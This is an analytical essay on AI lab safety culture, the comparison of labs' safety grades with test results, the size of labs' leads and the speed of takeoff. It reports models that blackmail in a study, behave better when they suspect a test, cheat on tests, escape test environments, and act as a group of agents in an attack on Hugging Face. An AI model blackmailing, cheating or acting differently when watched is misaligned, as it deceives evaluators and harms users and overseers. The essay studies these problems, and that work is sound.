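A lab's safety culture might be easier to see in how quickly it finds a fault, admits it and trains it out. By that standard Anthropic did well with Mythos 5, if the fault is really fixed. Anthropic credits better training, but XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about this, and that the apparent improvement could instead come from newer models being better at noticing when they are being tested.

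### Models that suspect a test

In one variation of Anthropic's 2025 blackmail study, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that the situation was a test. The difference suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model's belief affected its behaviour.

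Recent models are far more likely to consider that they might be in a test. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. OpenAI has said the same about its newer models in general terms, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

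A hypothetical model shows how suspecting a test could distort a measurement. Suppose it misbehaves 40% of the time when it takes a situation to be real and 4% of the time when it suspects a test. If it suspects 10% of tests, its measured rate is 36%. If a later version suspects 96% of them and is otherwise identical, the measured rate is about 5%. The later version would look much safer but would behave no better with customers.

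Whether this happened with Mythos 5.2 depends on how often its predecessors suspected a test and how they responded. Anthropic looks inside its models for signs that such a suspicion has affected a choice. cheema (2026) collects the figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic found such signs in 32% of the transcripts it audited for Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. If the invented model's awareness rose from 32% to 43%, its measured rate would fall only from 28% to 25%, so that increase couldn't explain a fall from 39% to 3%. But the awareness figures don't come from the sandbox tests, and they don't include Mythos 5, where the fall began. cheema complains that Anthropic measures how often its models suspect a test but hardly estimates how much their behaviour changes when they do.

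The most likely explanation is that the result came mostly from training and partly from the models' awareness of being tested, though nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed. The problem is worse when comparing labs, because models that recognise tests more often may score better without being any safer, and no published cross-lab ranking corrects for this.

Testers can make their tests more realistic or look inside the model for signs that it suspects a test, though labs rarely give outsiders the access needed to look inside. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Their advice doesn't cover good behaviour, which is still hard to interpret when the model suspects a test.

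### How far the grades predict the results

The table sets the practice grades beside results for four American labs.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average practice grade, July 2026 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Blackmail, June 2025 | 96% (Claude Opus 4) | 80% (GPT-4.1) | 96% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 80% (Grok 3 Beta) |
| AISI's cheating test, July 2026 | 7.8–9.1% | 11.4–14.1% | | |
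| FAR.AI's jailbreaks, July 2026 | Held | Held | Broke | Broke |
| Gray Swan's cheating test, December 2026, best reported model | 4.1% | 0.8% | 8.0% | 50.9% |

Gray Swan's ranking matches the grades except that the top two companies are reversed. But four companies can be ranked in 24 ways, and four of those match the grades exactly or with one neighbouring pair swapped, so a random ranking would do as well one time in six. The blackmail results don't match the grades at all, and AISI tested only two companies. The grades do fairly well at separating the top of the industry from the bottom on misuse and cheating, but they are little help to a customer deciding whether to trust Anthropic's next model more than OpenAI's.

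Even where grades and results agree, safety practices may not be the cause. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have large safety teams and business customers who complain when an agent deletes their files, and either factor could lead to both good documents and well-behaved models. xAI also has plenty of money, yet it got poor grades and poor results. That suggests priorities have some effect, but xAI is only one company.

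Unequal capability also complicates the comparison. According to AISI's July summary, AISI and CAISI jointly found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models on cyber capability. A less capable model can refuse fewer dangerous requests and still do less damage. Suppose one lab's model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, but its help raises an attacker's chance of success by 20 percentage points. Another lab's weaker model refuses half of them, but its help raises the chance by only 0.5 points. The average dangerous request then raises the attacker's chance of success by 0.2 points with the first model and 0.25 with the second, so the two are about equally dangerous despite their very different refusal rates.

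The risk of accidents also depends on capability. Breaking out of a test environment takes skill, and OpenAI and Anthropic had the worst escapes partly because they had some of the most capable agents and gave them difficult hacking tasks. Amodei worries that a more capable swarm of agents that behaved no worse could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, a lab has to improve its models' behaviour at least as fast as their abilities to keep the danger from growing.

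Incident counts can also mislead because a conscientious lab reports more of its incidents. If one company has 10 incidents and discloses 8, and another has 30 and discloses 5, the first looks worse. Anthropic disclosed its three cases itself, while Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems on 16 July, five days before OpenAI confirmed its part. AISI discovered the Mythos 5 incident only because the model was running on AISI's own systems. Nobody knows how many similar events have happened inside companies that publish less.

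### Failures too rare to see

The most important differences in risk between labs' models may be the hardest to measure. Suppose one lab's agents have a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something catastrophic on each task, and another's have a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. A test of 475 runs, the size AISI used, would probably not distinguish them, because the more dangerous agents would complete it without a catastrophe about 95% of the time and the safer ones almost always. If each lab's agents did a million tasks a day, the first lab could expect 100 catastrophes a day and the second one.

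Testers therefore rely on smaller failures as a warning. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports Gray Swan's view that a model that cheats when little is at stake is likely to cause worse trouble when the stakes are higher. Faisal reports that, in Anthropic research published in August, models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. If the connection holds between companies as well as within one model's training, xAI's models should worry people more than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. But Hugging Face's attackers came from OpenAI, whose models had cheated at a rate of only 11% to 14% in AISI's July tests.

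For loss of control, nobody has shown whether labs with better safety grades build safer models. The shared tests also leave out much of what made the Hugging Face attack dangerous. They mostly judge one agent or one conversation at a time, but METR's investigators found that OpenAI's agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. A tester who had run any one of those 1,200 agents by itself would probably have recorded an ordinary case of cheating.

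## How the size of the lead and the speed of progress change the answer

Making a model safer takes time, and a lab that is ahead of its rivals can take some time without falling behind them. If the nearest rival is three months behind, the lab can pause for three months to trace a strange result or tighten its security and still be level when it resumes. A careless lab will probably use its lead to win customers instead.

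A lab can also use up its lead gradually. If it has a three-month lead and drops to half its rivals' pace, they catch up after six months. If it drops to three-quarters, they catch up after a year. Either way, the frontier ends up three months behind where it would have been. A lab that slows down alone can't delay the frontier by more than its lead, because once a rival has caught up, the rival sets the pace. In September, Amodei wrote of gaining an extra year or two, which is several times longer than any lab's lead seems to be.

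As a rough guide, each month of safety research in Gan's race model lowers the danger at every later stage of takeoff by about 8%. A three-month pause therefore lowers it by 23% and a year's pause by 64%, minus any danger from continuing to use the lab's current model during the pause. Gan chose the 8% rate to fit another group's worked example and did not measure it. If useful safety research needs stronger models to experiment on, an early pause would reduce the danger by less.

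That is a reason to save the lead for late in takeoff. In Gan's calibration, the riskier half of takeoff lasts only about 3 of 18 months, so a lab that kept a three-month lead for that stretch could double the time it spent there. The lab would have to recognise the stretch when it came and still be ahead. A thief who copied its weights could wipe out the lead in a day, so Anthropic's security work is partly a way of protecting its lead.

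### How far apart the labs are

Estimates of the gap between the best closed models and the best models with downloadable weights range from two months to ten, depending on the test and the date. Raschka puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind, counting from 1 September, when a closed public model first reached the same score. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it has grown by a day every day since. Among earlier models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at launch and DeepSeek-R1 was 130. A lead measured this way grows until a rival's next release and then drops, so a single figure can mislead.

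Other measures give gaps longer than three months. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January on its general capability index, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. The private benchmarks are probably the better guide, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. The three-month figure therefore probably understates the gap.

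The gap is also wider in cybersecurity. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3 from China's Z.ai, scores as well as closed models did six to seven months earlier. Maintainers needed five months to fix all 10,000 software flaws in the earlier example, so a six-month gap would give them enough time. But the gap helps only if every closed lab ahead of the open-weight models restricts its model too, and OpenAI matched the relevant abilities of Anthropic's Mythos in less than four months.

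Kimi and GLM are both Chinese, so these are also rough measures of how far China is behind the American frontier. They are broadly consistent with the limit of 6 to 12 months that Amodei put on the American lead. The best evidence for the gaps between the leading closed labs is his remark that they are rarely more than a few months apart, along with the interval between Mythos and OpenAI's equivalent. Which gap matters depends on the danger. An attacker needs a capable model with weak safeguards and may have to wait half a year for one, while a lab considering a pause has to worry about its nearest rival of any kind, which may be only weeks behind.

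### What a three-month lead is worth

METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes skilled people. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a three-month lead makes the leader's horizon about 1.8 times as long as its rival's (2^(3/3.6)). The best public models reach up to 27 hours, and a rival three months behind a 27-hour model would reach about 15. If a cyberattack would take a skilled person 20 hours, the leader's model would succeed more than half the time and the rival's less than half.

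A month of lead is worth more when progress is faster. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, and that closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long. That ratio assumes that task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months. With METR's newer doubling time, the same lag would give a ratio of 2.3. If the doubling time fell to one month during takeoff, a three-month lead would give a ratio of eight.

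The factor of 1.8 does not mean that the leader's model is 1.8 times as capable, let alone 1.8 times as dangerous. As Gregory Lewis explains in *General capability* (2026), nobody has a scale for AI on which each step is the same amount of improvement, the way each degree on a thermometer is the same increase in temperature. Doubling a model's horizon from one hour to two might matter far less than doubling it from 20 hours to 40, or far more.

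Time horizons also mostly reflect work that a computer can check. When METR added some tasks that need judgement, models did much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Alignment research needs a lot of this kind of judgement, so a lab could be well ahead on software tasks but have AI that is not much more help with the safety work it wants to use its lead for.

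### Why six weeks bought two or three days

Lifland estimates that Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect can be much shorter than the delay because Anthropic's research continues, with help from its existing Claude models. When pretraining starts, its staff can use what they have learned since November, and probably more computing power.

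Delaying a model therefore postpones dangerous capabilities mainly because researchers go without its help for a while. As a rough calculation, if the next model would make Anthropic's research 6% faster, going without it for 42 days would set that research back about 2.5 days. If the model would make research 50% faster, the same delay would set it back 21 days. Late in takeoff, when each model may speed up research a great deal, a delay of the same length could therefore postpone dangerous capabilities by much more than it does now.

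In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), the pseudonymous annawang argues that delaying training leads to an "algorithmic overhang", in which better methods pile up unused and the next model can make a bigger jump. Instead, annawang would let training continue and delay the use of the finished model.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate how much later artificial superintelligence (ASI) would arrive if a lab waited before using each new model in its research. In the model, a 14-day wait delays ASI by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delays it by 126. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the lab waits again for every new model. But each wait adds less than its full length to the delay, because researchers keep working with the best model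 they already have, which is only slightly behind.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85. He assumes, optimistically by his own account, that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of runaway self-improvement and the dangerous end point. Six 14-day waits would then gain the lab only 84 days, even if it did no research while it waited.

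Limits on pretraining alone have the same weakness. OpenAI's Pachocki has proposed that labs agree on common limits, based partly on perplexity, and promise not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. He listed progress outside pretraining among the proposal's problems. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think the limits would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that labs may use for AI research, which would also slow smaller experiments.

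In the announcement that StanislavKrym quoted, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. That may be true of Anthropic's releases and sales, since customers might wait weeks longer for the next Claude. Measured by progress towards dangerous capabilities, the delay is tiny, but it also does little to weaken Anthropic's position, because three days is 5% of a two-month lead. Anyone who thinks the delay achieved almost nothing can't also argue that it let somebody worse win the race.

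### Four combinations of lead and takeoff

How much a lead helps also depends on how long takeoff lasts. Ajeya Cotra, in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), suggests judging its speed by physical technology. Cotra asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year if AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. Cotra suspects that many people who expect human-level AI soon but aren't very worried about it think the number is small.

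Here, a fast takeoff lasts six months and a slow one five years, while a short lead is two months and a long one twelve. If two labs would otherwise go through takeoff at the same speed, a leader that enters it two months before its nearest rival can take two months longer and still finish at the same time. The table shows how long the leader could take in each case.

| | Fast takeoff (6 months) | Slow takeoff (60 months) |
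|---|---|---|
| Short lead (2 months) | 8 months, or 33% longer | 62 months, or 3% longer |
| Long lead (12 months) | 18 months, or three times as long | 72 months, or 20% longer |

One lab's safety culture comes closest to deciding the outcome, for better or worse, when the lead is long and takeoff is fast. With a one-year lead and a six-month takeoff, the leader could triple the length of takeoff, or go through it at full speed and finish six months before its nearest rival began. Congress would struggle to pass a law in that time, and rivals would have little chance to learn from the leader's example or correct its mistakes. A few people in one company would decide whether to use the extra year. Even a good safety culture may fail if, as the AI Futures Project thinks, a year is far too short.

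With a short lead and a fast takeoff, the leader's choices still matter a great deal, but other labs' choices matter too. In Gan's proportions, the riskier half of a six-month takeoff would last one month, and a two-month lead would let a careful leader spend three months on it. Soon afterwards its rival would go through the same stretch with its own habits. The leader's culture could prevent a disaster at its own lab, but to prevent one at the rival, the leader would have to persuade it to stop as well or build AI good enough to defend against whatever the rival released. The leader would also have hardly any time to write new procedures, so it would depend on the habits and plans it already had.

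In a slow takeoff, a two-month lead means very little. Over five years, the leader can be only 3% slower than its rivals without losing that lead, and they will probably pass it several times. Still, 3% of a frontier lab's effort is enough for a lot of testing, and the lab's example has time to spread. Frontier safety frameworks took about two years to go from Anthropic's first policy to California law, so that could happen twice in five years. Courts could decide cases, and regulators could hire people who understand the models. One lab's culture could influence what the others do, though it would not decide the outcome.

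A lab with a year's lead in a slow takeoff could work more slowly than its rivals for years and still finish level with them. It would make the strongest case for the race to the top, because rivals would have no reason to think caution had held it back. Its culture would matter a good deal, both directly and as an example, though governments would have time to overrule the lab. But a year's lead would be hard to keep for five years while rivals hired the lab's staff, read its papers and trained their models on its models' outputs.

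### How fast takeoff is likely to be

Recent evidence has moved several forecasters towards a fast takeoff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's inside study of Anthropic. The study found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speedup, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

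In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project then brought their forecasts forward. They expect what they call a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless the labs deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human team without AI. Before the study, the forecaster who expected it soonest had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

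Tom Davidson argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that AI could fully automate AI research soon without setting off an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. An explosion depends on whether each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a larger improvement next time. AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace without causing a shortage of computing power for experiments, which Davidson thinks rules out the strongest versions of the view that computing power is a bottleneck. A shortage could still appear later, and some better methods may work only at larger scales, so labs might have to wait for more chips to find them. Davidson moved strongly towards shorter timelines but only moderately towards an explosion, which he calls far from inevitable.

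If the AI Futures Project is right, the labs are heading into a fast takeoff with a short lead. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (2026), Nikola Jurkovic, who works at METR, says superintelligence may arrive by early 2028. Jurkovic thinks that unless the leading company solves alignment during the intelligence explosion, avoiding catastrophe may well require a pause or a drastic slowdown within 6 to 12 months. One of the best options for campaigners would then be to persuade the labs to slow down without government help. Jurkovic also recommends lobbying California, but would turn to Washington only after an incident roughly ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack. A short timetable therefore makes the labs' willingness to act more important, because there may be nobody else to act in time.

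### How much time politics can add

Governments can give a lab much more time than its lead over competitors can. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, compares scenarios that differ in how much political will exists and how much time that provides.

- Plan A: Strong international cooperation gives developers about ten years for heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled takeoff.
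- Plan B: The US government secures one to three years of lead for concentrated work on safety.
- Plan C: The leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months to work on misalignment. It aims to hand over to trustworthy AI systems quickly, even if the handover is "janky".
- Plan D: The institution gives minimal support, and a small team inside the company does what it can with limited computing power.

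Greenblatt adds a Plan E, with less will still.

One lab's safety culture makes the difference between Plans C and D. The rivals, laws and lead could be the same in both, but the plans differ in whether the company's leaders are willing to use its lead for safety. Plan A depends much less on any single company, because governments would control the pace and the lab would mainly make the decisions that a common rule leaves open.

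Plan C covers a wide range of leads. In Gan's model, two months of safety research lower the danger at later stages by about 16%, and nine months lower it by 54%. The public leads of late 2026 are nearer the bottom of the range. Anthropic's conduct fits Plan C in some ways, since its leaders ordered the delay and moved staff to safety and security, but the lead it has given up so far is closer to what one would expect in Plan D.

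### Leads that outsiders can't see

All these comparisons leave out unreleased models, and about four months passed between Anthropic's first Mythos-class model and its public release of one. If a lab's best public model is three months ahead of a rival's and its best internal model is four months ahead of that, its true lead could be seven months. The lead would be shorter if the rival also had a better model it hadn't released.

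Outsiders have trouble measuring such a lead even when they have access to the company. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to redact information that could accelerate other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which of them depended on redacted evidence. Anthropic's reason is good for both safety and business, but the redactions leave rivals and lawmakers unable to judge how far ahead the company is.

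A lab that knows little about its rivals' internal models will find it harder to use a lead for safety. Suppose two labs each have a secret model, and one is five months ahead. If its leaders believe the rival is only a few weeks behind, they will think they have no time to spare for safety and keep racing. Under Anthropic's February 2026 policy, a clear lead is one of the conditions for its commitment to delay, so the less Anthropic knows about its rivals' internal models, the less often that commitment applies. Evidence that a lab is doubling its own pace is also little help in judging its lead, because the lead grows only if its rivals have sped up less.

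A hidden model also poses a danger that few people can see. To address this, annawang proposes requiring a lab to send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and then wait before using a new version for anything but safety testing. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90. The auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency, for example if the lab needed a corrected model to counter one that was already doing harm. These records would give the auditor the date of each new internal version and, combined with test results, could reveal the size of the hidden lead. Outsiders would learn nothing from them unless the auditor could publish them.

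### When the careful lab is behind

A careful lab that is behind has no lead to use for safety work, but it affects how much time the leader has for it. Suppose the careful lab is four months behind the leader and a third lab is six months behind the leader. If the careful lab closes its gap to one month, the leader's time for safety work falls from four months to one. If it doesn't try to close the gap and promises not to overtake while the leader works on safety, the leader has six months before the third lab catches up. OpenAI's charter makes a somewhat similar promise.

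Holding back in this way helps only if the leader would use the time well. A careless leader would face less competition, and the careful lab might do more good by catching up, though its own precautions make that harder. In a six-month takeoff, a lab that starts two months late and spends two extra months on safety finishes four months after the leader. By then the leader's systems may have done whatever harm they were going to do.

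In a slow takeoff the follower has better options, because it can overtake later and because, as Amodei acknowledges, the race to the top still works for a lab that is behind. The follower can also study whatever the leader releases. If it publicly reports a dangerous fault, the leader has to respond, and the leader's customers and regulators learn about the fault. This takes technical skill and access to the leader's models.
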